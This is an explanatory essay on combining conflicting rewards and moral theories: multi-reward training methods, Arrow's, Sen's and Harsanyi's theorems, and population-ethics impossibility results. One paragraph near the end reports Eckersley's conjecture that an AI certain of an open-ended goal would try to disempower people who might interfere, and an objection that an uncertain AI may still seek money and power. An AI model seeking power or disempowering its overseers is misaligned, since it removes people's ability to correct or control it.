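Normalising each reward by its spread is the variance method from moral uncertainty, applied separately to each group of answers. It stops one reward from swamping another because of its units, but it makes the exchange rate between them depend on which answers the model happened to write. It also doesn't ensure that the more important reward takes priority. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective was much easier than another, models often concentrated on the easy one even if it had a lower weight. Giving the easy reward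 only when the harder one had reached a threshold worked better. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) goes further, combining a main reward with a secondary one so that an answer the main reward counts against can never outrank one it favours.

*RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) uses softmin to address a different weakness of sums, which is that a high score for correctness can make up for a low one for safety or formatting. It combines up to 17 rewards this way. When *b* is small, softmin is close to the mean of the scores minus *b*/2 times their variance, so it penalises uneven performance. For example, C's two scores at *k* = 1 have a mean of 180 and a variance of 19,600. With *b* at 0.001, the penalty is 9.8 and the result is 170.2, as in the table above.

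On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, a model with 14 billion parameters scored 0.254 after training with this method and 0.207 with Liu and colleagues' method. Montero and colleagues also saw less decline late in training than with other methods. The gain suggests that attending to the weakest reward can improve overall results. But variance across rewards is meaningful only if the rewards are in comparable units, so softmin still requires choosing a scale first.

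Another recent approach, in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), considers the worst case across different ways of weighting the objectives. The paper calls each weighting a preference and trains the system on preferences that it serves badly. A short proof shows why. If a change helps 90% of preferences by one unit and harms the worst-served 10% by one unit, the average rises by 0.8, so a system that maximises the average will accept the change, while one that maximises the minimum will reject it. The paper's training objective moves towards the minimum as one of its settings increases, much as softmin does with *b*.

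### Reward models with arbitrary scales

Some rewards come from reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding a constant to the scores of every answer to a prompt therefore doesn't change these probabilities, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

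*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) deals with this by choosing a reference answer for each prompt. It subtracts the reference's score from the score of each new answer and applies the function

log[1/(1 + exp(−*x*))],

where *x* is the difference. The fraction inside the logarithm is the predicted probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference. This function is the same as softmin, with *b* = 1, applied to *x* and zero. An answer that falls far below the reference loses almost a full point for each further point it drops, while one that is already far above it gains almost nothing by improving.

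Suppose one answer is 4 points above the reference on helpfulness and 2 below it on harmlessness, and a second answer is half a point above on both. Adding the differences favours the first answer, with a total of 2 against 1. After the transformation, the first scores about −2.15 and the second about −0.95, so the more balanced second answer wins.

The method gets a common unit from the data, since a difference of one point multiplies the odds of being preferred by about 2.7 in every reward model. That unit measures how reliably people prefer one answer to another, which may not match how much the difference matters. For example, nearly everyone might prefer tidy formatting but disagree about a serious risk. Ethical theories don't come with such data. Someone also still has to pick the reference answer, which serves as a disagreement point.

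A more drastic remedy is to discard the sizes of the scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GOPO, a method that replaces each answer's score with its rank in the group. The reasoning is that reward models learn only from comparisons, so a gap of 0.6 may reflect a real difference between some answers and mean nothing between others. Ranks remove the arbitrary units, as the Borda Rule does for ethical theories. They also share the Borda Rule's weakness, because if the model writes several slightly different answers that rank between two others, the gap between those two grows although neither has changed.

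## Whether any rule can do without an exchange rate

Two tests help identify what a rule's verdict depends on. The rescaling test is to multiply one theory's numbers by a positive constant, or add a constant to all of them, and see whether the choice changes. The theory is still the same, so any change comes from the units used to write it down. The option test is to add or remove an option that nobody ends up choosing and see whether the choice among the others changes.

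Fixed weights fail the rescaling test. At *k* = 1, B wins among A, B and C, but multiplying the averages by 8 makes C win. Ng's curve fails too, though this is harder to see because the formula uses the number of people. That number is the total divided by the average, so another way to write the score is

score = total × average / (total + *m* × average).

Multiplying the averages by ten therefore has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying *m* by ten. If *m* starts at 10, the winner changes from C to B. Fixed weights, the curve and softmin pass the option test because they score each population using only its own total and average.

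Normalisation reverses the results. If the averages become a million times larger, so does their spread, and the two changes cancel out, leaving the choice the same. But adding E, the thousand lives at 1, changes the choice under variance normalisation from C to A. Newberry and Ord's parliament has the same weakness. With 45% credence in the Total View, the delegates agree on C if the options are A, B and C. If E is added, they can't find a compromise, and the Average View's majority elects A.

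| Rule | Rescaling one theory | Adding an unchosen option | What decides between conflicting theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, Ng's curve, softmin | Can change the choice | No effect | The scale of the numbers |
| Borda Rule | No effect | Can change the choice | How many options lie in between |
| Range or variance normalisation within one choice | No effect | Can change the choice | The spread of the available options |
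| Nash bargaining from the worst values | No effect | Can change the choice | The worst available options |
| Nash bargaining from a fixed outcome | No effect | No effect | The outcome someone picked |
| Majority vote on each pair | No effect | No effect on any pair | Credences, but the result can be a cycle |
| Lottery between the theories' favourites | No effect | No effect | Credences, but the result is a set of chances |
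| My Favourite Theory | No effect | No effect | The most probable theory |

### Arrow's and Sen's theorems

The pattern in the table follows from a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow asked how a society could turn its members' rankings into one collective ranking. He used only rankings because he saw no way to tell how strong one person's preference must be to offset someone else's opposite preference, which is the exchange rate problem with people in place of theories.

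MacAskill and colleagues carry the comparison over to moral uncertainty by treating each theory as a voter and weighting it by its credence. In those terms, the conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists are as follows:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
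- If every theory ranks one option above another, the combined ranking does too.
- The combined ranking of two options depends only on how the theories rank those two. This condition is called independence.
- No single theory gets its way on every pair.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options.

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that using full value functions instead of rankings is not enough to escape the problem. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli 2022) states the result for people's welfare. Applied to ethical theories, it covers rules that use all the numbers but whose ranking never changes when one theory's numbers are rescaled separately. If such a rule ranks the options completely and consistently for every set of value functions, and respects unanimity and independence, it must follow a single theory.

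The first of the proof's two steps shows that rescaling and independence together reduce the numbers to rankings. On the Total View, B is worth 400 and A is worth 200. Subtracting 200 and multiplying by a million turns these into 200 million and 0, and other rescalings can turn them into any two numbers that keep B higher. With only two options, a large gap is therefore indistinguishable from a small one. A third option, C, would let us compare the gap between B and A with the gap between C and A, but independence forbids using it.

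The second step shows that a theory that prevails on one pair of options prevails on every pair. Suppose the combined ranking puts B above A, as the Total View does, although the Average View disagrees. Now consider F, a population of four people at 45. Both views rank A above F, so by unanimity the combined ranking does too, and it must therefore also put B above F. But the Average View ranks F above B, so the Total View has prevailed on a second pair. By independence, it prevails on that pair whatever the views imply about other options. Similar steps extend this to every pair. If the combined ranking had started with A above B, the Average View would have prevailed everywhere instead, and starting with a tie leads to a contradiction. With more than two theories, further steps of this kind narrow the group that prevails to a single theory.

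Eckersley suggests that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, on the grounds that it assumes that preferences are incomparable and that voters need an incentive to be honest. Honest voting is not one of the theorem's five conditions. The theorem does assume incomparability, but someone who has several theories and no exchange rate between them can't compare them either. Designers could escape the theorem by giving a system a common scale, but they would then be supplying the exchange rate themselves.

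### What each rule gives up

The independence condition is stricter than the option test. Arrow illustrated the condition with a candidate who dies after the votes are in, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this example doesn't quite fit, because it removes an option. Arrow's condition applies when the list of options stays the same and people change how they rank a third option.

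This difference explains how a rule can pass both tests without contradicting the theorem. Nash bargaining passes both if the disagreement point is a fixed outcome, such as a world with one person in it, because adding E to the list doesn't move that point. But the ranking of A and B still depends on this third outcome, since B scores higher if the one person is at −50 and A scores higher if they are at 30. Broad normalisation, which uses every choice a person might face, also passes both tests, but its rankings depend on what that larger set contains. Neither rule depends on which options are available, but someone still has to choose the disagreement point or the larger set.

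MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to normalise within each choice, partly because nobody can survey every possible option. They accept that this fails the option test, and give the example of Jason, a manager with three candidates for a job. Ana is a single mother with no other prospects, Ben is the best qualified, and Carl comes from a poor background but has other offers. (The names are additions.)

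| Jason's credence | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Ana | Ben | Carl |
| 30% | Ben | Carl | Ana |
| 40% | Carl | Ana | Ben |

Under the Borda Rule, Jason should hire Carl. If Ana withdraws, he should hire Ben, because theories with 60% of his credence rank Ben above Carl. MacAskill and colleagues consider two objections to this reversal. The first is that someone might exploit Jason through a series of trades, but they doubt this argument. The second is that voters could manipulate the result, and they reply that theories can't. They admit that someone could still reasonably find the reversal unacceptable. Neither reply explains why Ana's application should be a reason to prefer Carl to Ben.

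A majority vote on each pair satisfies independence but doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. In Jason's case, each candidate loses to one of the others, so nobody is best.

A milder proposal keeps strict preferences transitive but drops that requirement for ties. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that the rules this allows give a veto to each member of some group. If the Total and Average Views both have a veto, one population ranks above another only when both views rank it higher. C then ranks above D, but B ties with both. The rule excludes D and leaves A, B and C equally acceptable, so it doesn't help someone choose among those three.

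Lotteries also fail to give a definite answer, but in a different way. If the two views have equal credence, a lottery between their favourite options gives A and B a 50% chance each. It doesn't rank A and B, and it never selects C.

A rule can also avoid an exchange rate if the theories have a meaningful zero. Sen's theorem allows adding a constant to a theory's numbers as well as multiplying them. Baccelli describes rules that meet all the other conditions if only multiplication is allowed and every value is positive. One such rule raises each theory's value to the power of the credence in that theory, then multiplies the results together. This is the Nash formula with zero as the disagreement point. At equal credences, C wins, and neither multiplying all the averages by a million nor adding E changes this.

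This may suit the Total and Average Views, since both can use the point at which a life is neither good nor bad as zero. It would not suit theories without such a point, because the choice of zero can change the winner. Adding 1,000 to every total, for example, makes A win. The rule also cannot handle misery, because two negative numbers have a positive product. Four people at −50 have a total of −200 and an average of −50, so they would score 10,000, the same as A. Multiplying also compares the views, since a 1% rise in the total counts the same as a 1% rise in the average.

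### My Favourite Theory

The theorem also doesn't rule out letting one theory decide. Under My Favourite Theory, a person follows whichever theory they have the most credence in. This requires no comparison between theories, and the resulting ranking is as consistent as the theory itself. Someone choosing among A, B and C picks B if they have 51% credence in the Total View, and A if they have 49%.

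In 2014, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a version of the rule that people should follow the moral theory they find most probable. As MacAskill and colleagues describe it, their version corrects two faults in the simple rule. The first arises when theories are equally probable. If John is evenly split between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view, the simple rule lets him sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Gustafsson and Torpman's version rules out the punishment, because it makes him follow a theory he hasn't violated more recently than the other. The second fault is that when the favourite theory permits two options, the simple rule allows either, even if a less probable theory forbids one of them. Their version uses the next most probable theory to break the tie.

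A more serious objection is that the favourite theory can depend on how theories are counted. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism. If the 90% is spread evenly over ten varieties of utilitarianism, each has only 9%, so egoism becomes the favourite. The person may then have to do something they are 90% sure is wrong, even if all ten varieties agree that it is wrong.

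Gustafsson and Torpman reply that two theories count as one if the person is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues answer with the case of Tracy, who is deciding whether to accept a slightly smaller total benefit for a more equal distribution. She has 2% credence in utilitarianism, which opposes this, and 98% in prioritarianism, which supports it. But she isn't sure how much extra weight the worse off should get, so her 98% is spread over 98 versions that differ in a few rare cases. Her favourite theory is therefore utilitarianism.

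Gustafsson has since suggested grouping theories whose values are comparable, choosing the group with the most credence, and maximising expected choiceworthiness within it. That would help Tracy if the versions of prioritarianism shared a scale, but if they don't, she still has to follow utilitarianism. The method also requires exchange rates again, within each group. My Favourite Theory passes the option test but fails a similar test on the list of theories.

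Another rule, My Favourite Option, chooses the option most likely to be permissible. Splitting a theory doesn't change the result, because theories that agree about a choice count together. But Newberry and Ord note that this rule can produce cycles, as majority voting can.

Both rules also ignore how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. A third is slightly wrong on both. The third looks like the sensible choice, but neither rule can recommend it because no theory permits it. These rules avoid exchange rates, but they exclude the kind of compromise that many people want when combining theories.

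### Harsanyi's theorem

While Arrow and Sen studied rules for every possible set of value functions, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 about a single set. It assumes that each theory ranks lotteries by their expected value, that the combined ranking does the same using its own value function, and that the combined ranking places two lotteries level whenever every theory does. The combined value function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' value functions, plus a constant.

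The running case illustrates why. A coin toss between A and B has an expected total of 300 and an expected average of 37.5. A population of eight people at 37.5 has the same total and average, so it is equal to the coin toss on both views. It must also be equal in the combined ranking, so its value must lie halfway between the values of A and B. Fixed weights satisfy this condition at every *k*. At *k* = 8, for instance, all three populations score 600. Ng's curve doesn't satisfy it. At *m* = 10, the population of eight scores 16.7, while A scores 14.3 and B scores 15.4. Someone who used the curve to value lotteries would prefer the population of eight to the coin toss, even though the two are equal on both views.

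Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up theories' values but doesn't determine the weights. Every value of *k* meets its assumptions, so A, B and C can each still win. Range normalisation fits the theorem within each choice, but its weights change from one choice to the next.

A parliament's combined ranking need not have a stable value function of its own. With 45% credence in the Total View, the delegates choose C over A when E is unavailable, but A over C when E is available. No single value function can account for both choices. A defender can reply that a parliament represents several views, so there is no reason to expect it to decide like one person with one set of values. But Newberry and Ord acknowledge that a parliament can rank options inconsistently and can make a series of decisions that is worse than an alternative according to every theory, and that these are reasons to favour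 MEC.

Theories that only rank options fall outside the theorem altogether, since they don't assign expected values to lotteries.

### Whether an implied rate is a defect

Eckersley claims that every scheme on the list contains a version of the exchange rate problem. This conflicts with Newberry and Ord's view that the parliament does not compare value between theories.

Baccelli's analysis of the theorems gives Eckersley some support. Because of rules such as range normalisation and the Borda Rule, most specialists believe that collective choice doesn't require comparisons of people's welfare, as long as one gives up independence. Baccelli argues that giving up independence allows such comparisons. For example, C is 60% of the way up both views' ranges whatever units are used, so we can compare its two positions without a common scale. Range normalisation treats equal positions as equally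 valuable. The Borda Rule compares how many options each theory ranks below a given one. Arrow himself later wrote that irrelevant alternatives "may permit empirically meaningful interpersonal comparisons".

This also applies to the parliament, since it implies the same exchange rate as range normalisation. Newberry and Ord are right that nobody has to judge how many units of total well-being a unit of average well-being is worth, but the procedure still involves a comparison that doesn't come from the theories.

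A defender could accept this but deny that the comparison expresses a moral judgement. A couple who spend alternate Christmases with each other's parents may never have asked which of them cares more about going. An observer could calculate weights that make this arrangement best, but the couple didn't use them to reach it. MacAskill and colleagues take a similar view of their own fallback, variance normalisation.

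Others reply that every choice implies a rate, so having one can't be a fault in itself. Choosing C over A and B does imply a *k* between 5.33 and 12, but some choices imply no fixed rate. Suppose the options are A, B and a population of eight people at 36, whose total is 288. Multiplying the total by the average gives this population 10,368, against 10,000 for each of the others, so it wins under the product rule. Under fixed weights, this population beats A only if *k* is below about 6.3 and beats B only if *k* is above about 10.2, so no fixed rate would select it.

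Allowing lotteries removes this exception, because a coin toss between A and B is better than that population on both views. In general, with lotteries available, any choice that no alternative beats on every theory is the best choice under some set of weights. So someone who is willing to use lotteries and doesn't want to pass up an improvement that every theory supports always acts as if they had an exchange rate.

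The remaining complaint is that the rate is arbitrary, and refusing to discuss it doesn't make it less arbitrary. MacAskill and colleagues point out that matching the Total and Average Views in a world containing a single person would let the Total View decide almost every real choice about population. They argue that aiming for equal influence is a good reason to prefer a less extreme rate. That reason comes from an idea of fairness between theories that neither theory contains. A rate can also be objectionable because it varies between decisions, which can waste opportunities to do better on every theory, as Sempere argued about fixed budgets.

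How much this matters depends on what the rule is for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, using only rankings is easier to justify in a voting method than in a method for judging which outcomes are better. Sen argued that a planner who makes such judgements may need further information, such as comparisons of welfare. Similarly, a parliament whose exchange rate is only a by-product may be acceptable for settling a disagreement, but it is harder to accept as an account of which population is better. Eckersley's paper is about the second use, since it discusses functions that are supposed to define what makes an outcome good.

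In software, the rate can be hard to notice. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) describe a program that must decide whether to censor a post containing "Napalm Girl", the photograph of a naked child during the Vietnam War. The program considers three features: the child's nudity, the photograph's historical importance and its place in the public domain. The first favours censoring the post, and the other two favour leaving it up. Counting the features that favour each option gives censorship one point and leaving the post up two. A rule that scores each option by its most decisive feature produces a tie.

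Counting features sets a one-to-one exchange rate between them. It also makes the result depend on how the designers divide them up. For example, Baum and Slavkovik's longer list of possible features includes that the photograph shows a living person. If that counted as another point for censorship, the score would be tied at two.

Baum and Slavkovik conclude that choosing a method of aggregation is a moral decision, and that asking the public doesn't avoid that decision, because someone must still decide whose views count and how to combine them. They want designers to state such assumptions and allow others to challenge them. Their own formula for moral uncertainty works like MEC. It takes all the values from one numerical scale, so a designer who used it would have to state and defend that scale too.

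## Checking the combined ranking against the impossibility theorems

Suppose a designer does state a scale, defends it and persuades everyone to accept it. That settles the exchange rate, but the resulting ranking of populations could still have unacceptable implications. Eckersley's impossibility claim is that it must, whichever scheme produced it. One of Arrhenius's simpler theorems provides a good test, because it has only four conditions. Each compares populations that differ only in how many people exist and how well off they are. As Eckersley presents them, they are roughly these:

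- **Quality.** There is at least one population of equally well-off, very happy people that is at least as good as any population in which everyone's life is barely worth living.
- **Inequality Aversion.** Take any high, middle and low levels of well-being, and any group at the high level. If a large enough group is at the low level, moving everybody in both groups to the middle level is at least as good as leaving them where they are.
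- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one has the same well-being, which is higher than anyone's in the other, then that population is better.
- **Dominance Addition.** Making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make a population worse.

The theorem is that no complete and consistent ranking of populations satisfies all four.

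### The cycle

Thomas (2016), in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives a short proof. It needs four populations, such as these:

| Population | Members | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 at 50 | 50,000 | 50 |
| Q | 1,000 at 51 and 50,000 at 1 | 101,000 | 1.98 |
| R | 51,000 at 2 | 102,000 | 2 |
| S | 51,000 at 3 | 153,000 | 3 |

Let P be the happy population that Quality promises.

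1. Q is at least as good as P, by Dominance Addition, because the original 1,000 people are better off and the newcomers' lives are worth living.
2. R is at least as good as Q, by Inequality Aversion, because 1,000 people lose so that 50,000 worse-off people can gain.
3. S is better than R, by Egalitarian Dominance.

It follows that S is better than P. But everyone in S has a life barely worth living, so Quality requires P to be at least as good as S.

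The argument doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If Quality holds only for a larger or happier population than P, the same steps work with more people in Q, R and S. Inequality Aversion guarantees that some number of worse-off people is large enough, and 50,000 is enough on both the Total and Average Views.

### Which condition each rule breaks

The proof doesn't depend on where the ranking came from. A rule that combines several theories into one complete, transitive ranking of populations produces another theory of population ethics, and the theorem applies to it as it does to the Total View. Including theories about other values doesn't avoid the theorem. Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, points out that it still applies to a ranking that gives weight to liberty or fairness, as long as well-being matters when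 everything else is equal. Arrhenius also notes that comparing different people's welfare, the usual way to avoid Arrow's theorem, doesn't avoid this one.

The table gives each rule's scores for the four populations.

| Rule | P | Q | R | S | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, or MEC on a fixed scale, *k* = 8 | 50,400 | 101,016 | 102,016 | 153,024 | Quality |
| Ng's curve, *m* = 10 | 49.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 3.00 | Dominance Addition |
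| Softmin, *k* = 8, *b* = 1 | 400 | 15.8 | 16 | 24 | Dominance Addition |
| Critical level of 10 | 40,000 | −409,000 | −408,000 | −357,000 | Dominance Addition |
| Geometrism, *r* = 1.1 | 550 | 561 | 22 | 33 | Inequality Aversion |
| Average × square root of *n* | 1,581 | 447 | 452 | 677 | Dominance Addition and Quality |

Fixed weights violate Quality at every *k*, because enough lives at 3 can outscore any happy population. MEC on a fixed scale also violates Quality if someone has some credence in the Total View and the rest in the Average View. With enough credence in critical-level views, lives at 1, 2 and 3 all count as losses, so the ranking satisfies Quality and violates Dominance Addition instead. It still implies the Effective Weak Repugnant Conclusion for lives just above the merged critical level.

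Ng's curve violates Dominance Addition even with far fewer newcomers than in Q. Raising 1,000 people from 50 to 51 and adding 1,000 people at 1 lowers the score from 49.5 to 25.9. Under softmin with *k* = 8, the same change lowers the score from 400 to 208, because the total is so large before and after the change that softmin follows the average.

The last row uses the Nash formula with equal credences and a disagreement point of zero. This formula breaks Dominance Addition in the table, and it also breaks Quality once S has about 278,000 people. A compromise can therefore break more conditions than either theory it combines.

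These results support Eckersley's impossibility claim for every rule in the table, but they qualify the example Eckersley gives for it. Unbounded weights on total utility do lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. Ng's curve and softmin avoid it but violate Dominance Addition.

Both the theorem and the objection to fixed weights assume that there is no largest possible population. Arrhenius (2000) states this assumption explicitly in *Future Generations*. If no more than 10 trillion people could ever exist, then 10 trillion people at 50 would have a higher total than any possible population at 3. Nobody could be added to that population either, so the Total View would satisfy all four conditions. Arrhenius thinks it would be odd for a moral theory's acceptability to depend on speculative facts about the size of the universe.

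### Rejecting Dominance Addition

A defender of Ng's curve might reject Dominance Addition. Q is extremely unequal, and they could think that the 50,000 people with lives barely worth living make Q worse than P, even though the original 1,000 people are better off. Arrhenius agrees that the condition is controversial.

In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) therefore gives a theorem without it. One of the replacement conditions, Weak Non-Sadism, requires some number of terrible lives to be so bad that adding any number of people with lives worth living is at least as good as adding those terrible lives. That number must be the same for every existing population.

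Ng's curve breaks this condition too. Suppose a billion people already live at 50, and the terrible addition is 1,000 lives at −1,000. Adding those lives lowers the score by about 0.001, while adding a trillion people at 1 lowers it from 50 to about 1.05, so the curve favours adding the terrible lives. If the terrible lives are more numerous or worse, the example only needs a larger starting population. Softmin has the same problem because it follows the average in large populations.

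Inequality Aversion is the other condition a critic might reject. Thomas notes that it is plausible only if well-being comes in small steps, so that a long series of slight losses, each perhaps worth no more than a gram of chocolate, leads from an excellent life to a poor one. Someone who thinks that excellent lives are in a higher class, and that no number of improvements to poor lives could make up for losing an excellent one, would rank Q above R. That person would have to accept that one of these slight losses moves a life into a lower class, or deny that such a series exists.

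### Cycles

The contradiction between the four comparisons depends on "better than" being transitive. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, have suggested that it isn't, so someone could accept all four comparisons and a circular ranking.

Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, argues that giving up transitivity doesn't solve the problem. Slightly stronger conditions imply that Q is better than P, S is better than Q, and P is better than S, so whichever of the three we choose, a better one was available. The contradiction therefore returns if we replace transitivity with the weaker requirement that every set of options contains at least one that is not worse than any other.

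One response is that such a choice is a moral dilemma, in which every option is wrong. Arrhenius finds this implausible because it should at least be possible to avoid acting wrongly. Another response is that the options are neither right nor wrong, since morality does not apply to circular cases. But then if a further option were to give everyone a terrible life, choosing that would also be neither right nor wrong, although it is clearly worse than all the others.

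### Rankings that change with the options, and lotteries

Range normalisation and the Borda Rule rank the options consistently within each choice, but they don't produce one ranking of all populations. If only P and S are available, both rules tie them at equal credences. If Q and R are added, both rank S above P and P above Q, which violates Quality and Dominance Addition.

Someone could say that this misses the point, because these rules are meant to guide choices and not to say which populations are better. Arrhenius answers with a version of the theorem about which choices are wrong. If P, Q, R and S are all available, the argument goes as follows:

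1. Choosing R is wrong, because the same number of people could all be better off in S.
2. If choosing R is wrong, so is choosing Q, which has the same number of people but more inequality and a lower average.
3. If choosing Q is wrong, so is choosing P, because Q improves the lives of everyone in P and adds only lives worth living.
4. If choosing P is wrong, so is choosing S, because P is the very happy population and everyone in S has a life barely worth living.

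Every option is then wrong, although Arrhenius thinks at least one must be permissible.

This version also applies to parliaments and lotteries. A parliament violates step 4 if it elects S and rules out the rest, and step 3 if it elects P. A lottery between the theories' favourites, P and S, violates step 3 because it allows P but excludes Q. Eckersley's impossibility claim therefore extends to schemes that don't produce a ranking, if the conditions about choice are as convincing as the original ones.

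Step 3 is the most doubtful. Q may be wrong only because R and S treat the same number of people better, which is no reason to reject P. A case of Parfit's that Arrhenius discusses suggests the same doubt. A woman can have a child with a mild disability, have the same child without the disability, or have no child. Having no child may be permissible even though it would be wrong to have the child with the disability when she could prevent it. If her family would be slightly happier with the child in either condition, step 3 seems to imply that having no child is wrong too. Arrhenius acknowledges that there may be extra reasons to doubt this condition when it applies to choices, but replies that weaker conditions can replace it, as they did in the original theorem.

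### Leaving comparisons undecided

Eckersley's preferred response is to stop requiring a complete ranking. A person or program could rank P above S, below S or equal to S, or leave the comparison undecided. Eckersley thinks "undecided" describes people who are torn between objectives better than "indifferent" does.

Eckersley proves that breaking the cycle requires leaving at least two comparisons undecided. Suppose a ranking satisfies Dominance Addition, Inequality Aversion and Egalitarian Dominance, and leaves only the comparison between P and S undecided. Then Q is at least as good as P, R is at least as good as Q, and S is better than R. By transitivity, S is better than P, which contradicts the assumption that P and S are undecided. The same reasoning applies to any other comparison in the cycle and to cycles of any length.

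If the Total and Average Views each have a veto, the combined ranking leaves only two comparisons undecided, P with Q and P with S, because the two views disagree about them. Both views rank R above Q and S above R.

Whether this ranking satisfies the conditions depends on their exact wording. Arrhenius allows rankings to be incomplete, and the theorems still hold, because a condition that says one population is "at least as good as" another isn't met when the ranking leaves that comparison undecided. Eckersley calls this "uncertain satisfaction", meaning that the ranking neither meets the condition nor contradicts it.

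The veto ranking satisfies all four conditions if we weaken Dominance Addition to require only that Q is not worse than P, and Quality to require only that S is not better than P. This is because the Total View never ranks Q below P, and the Average View never ranks S above P. The veto ranking therefore has an advantage over every complete ranking, but only because it leaves populations unranked in exactly the cases where people wanted to know how numbers compare with quality of life.

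Kitcher (2000), in *Parfit's Puzzle*, uses incompleteness to repair a compromise between the total and average views. In the simplest version, the score of a population below some threshold size is its total welfare, and the score of a larger one is its average welfare multiplied by the threshold. Kitcher doubts that there is one correct threshold, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap of sand. He therefore counts one population as better than another only if it scores at least as high on every reasonable threshold and higher on at least one.

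Suppose the reasonable thresholds run from 6 to 12. C then beats A and B at every threshold, but the order of A and B is undecided. Kitcher also proposes degrees of betterness. B beats A at thresholds above 8, which make up two thirds of the range, so B is better than A to degree two thirds. But if the reasonable thresholds run from 3 to 20, no pair among A, B and C is decided. The ranking therefore depends on which thresholds count as reasonable, which is the exchange rate problem again.

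### Spreading credence over complete rankings

Eckersley's other proposal is to keep complete rankings but be unsure which is correct. An agent might think there is a 70% chance that P is better than S. Each comparison in the cycle then has some probability of violating its condition. Eckersley proves that in a cycle with *n* links, at least one of these probabilities must be 1/*n* or more.

In a lottery over all the rankings that might be correct, each ranking breaks at least one link, since none can satisfy them all. The probabilities that the individual links are broken must therefore add up to at least 1. So at least one of the *n* links has a probability of 1/*n* or more of being broken, because otherwise the probabilities would add up to less than 1.

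The four-condition cycle has a bound of 25%. Half credence in the Total View and half in the Average View does worse, because Quality and Dominance Addition each fail with probability 50%. To reach 25%, someone could divide their credence equally among four rankings that each break a different condition:

- the Total View, which breaks Quality
- the Average View, which breaks Dominance Addition
- a ranking by the best-off person's well-being, which breaks Inequality Aversion
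- a ranking on which all populations are equally good, which breaks Egalitarian Dominance.

Hardly anyone believes the last of these. Someone who is certain that Egalitarian Dominance is true must think there is at least a one-in-three chance that a particular one of the other three conditions is false.

The bound becomes weak in long cycles. Another theorem in Thomas's note uses the principle that enough extra people can always make up for a slight fall in everyone's well-being. Lowering well-being from 50 to 2 one unit at a time takes 48 steps. Egalitarian Dominance and Quality complete a cycle of 50 links, so Eckersley's bound is only 2%. But 48 of the links apply the same principle, so the cycle uses only three principles, and at least one of them must fail with a probability of one third or more.

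The result can also be used to check software that estimates these probabilities. If a program gives each of the four comparisons a 90% chance of agreeing with its condition, the probabilities of failure add up to only 40%. No set of credences in complete rankings could produce those numbers. Eckersley notes that such a program would have contradictory preferences.

### Acting when the comparison is undecided

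An agent still has to choose between P and S, even if the ranking doesn't settle the choice. Eckersley suggests the agent could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the undecided options as equally good, or do research that might settle the question. Eckersley says none of these is ideal.

Doing nothing is often one of the disputed options. A health service that postpones a decision about treatment still affects how long its patients live. Asking a human supervisor to decide makes someone accountable, but the same impossibility theorem applies to the supervisor, whose answers can each be reasonable and still form a cycle, ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A.

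Treating undecided options as equally good causes a different problem. The veto ranking leaves A undecided against both C and D. If "undecided" meant "equally good", C and D would also have to be equally good, although C is better than D on both views. An agent could also exchange C for A and later A for D, which is worse than C on both views. It could avoid this by remembering that it gave up C. Eckersley suggests keeping records for a related reason, to help systems that learn from separate comparisons avoid cycles.

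Probabilities allow more flexible rules. An agent could choose at random among the options that are sufficiently likely to be best, favoring the likelier ones. Or it could take the option most likely to be best if that option's lead is large enough, and ask for help otherwise. Following the more probable side of each comparison would be unsafe, because it can lead to a cycle. With the four equally probable rankings above, each condition has a 75% chance of holding, so the agent would go from P to Q, then to R, S and back to P.

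Eckersley accepts that random choices will sometimes violate a condition, but argues that they won't systematically favour the same objectives. That is a good reason to use them for many small decisions, but a much weaker one for a decision about human extinction, which might come only once.

Eckersley also conjectures that moral uncertainty makes powerful AI systems less dangerous. A system that is certain of an open-ended goal would almost always try to disempower anyone who might interfere, whereas a system with uncertain goals would do so only if others probably threatened a wide range of its objectives. Eckersley proves neither conjecture. One objection to the second is that money and power are useful for many objectives, so a system that is unsure which objective is right may still have reason to seek them.

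### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

The most direct reply to the four-condition theorem is to reject Quality and accept that S is better than P. The Total View satisfies the other three conditions. Torbjörn Tännsjö, Richard Hare and Jesper Ryberg have argued that this conclusion is easier to accept than it seems, because ordinary comfortable lives may be only slightly better than lives barely worth living. They suggest that people find the conclusion repugnant because they imagine lives barely worth living as miserable.

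Arrhenius replies that how well off people are today is irrelevant. If present lives are barely worth living, the world is just in a worse state than we thought. We can still imagine much better lives and compare them with a huge number of poor ones. We can also start from ordinary lives, since Tännsjö's theory implies that for any population as well off as people in rich countries, some population of lives consisting of one minute of slight happiness is better.

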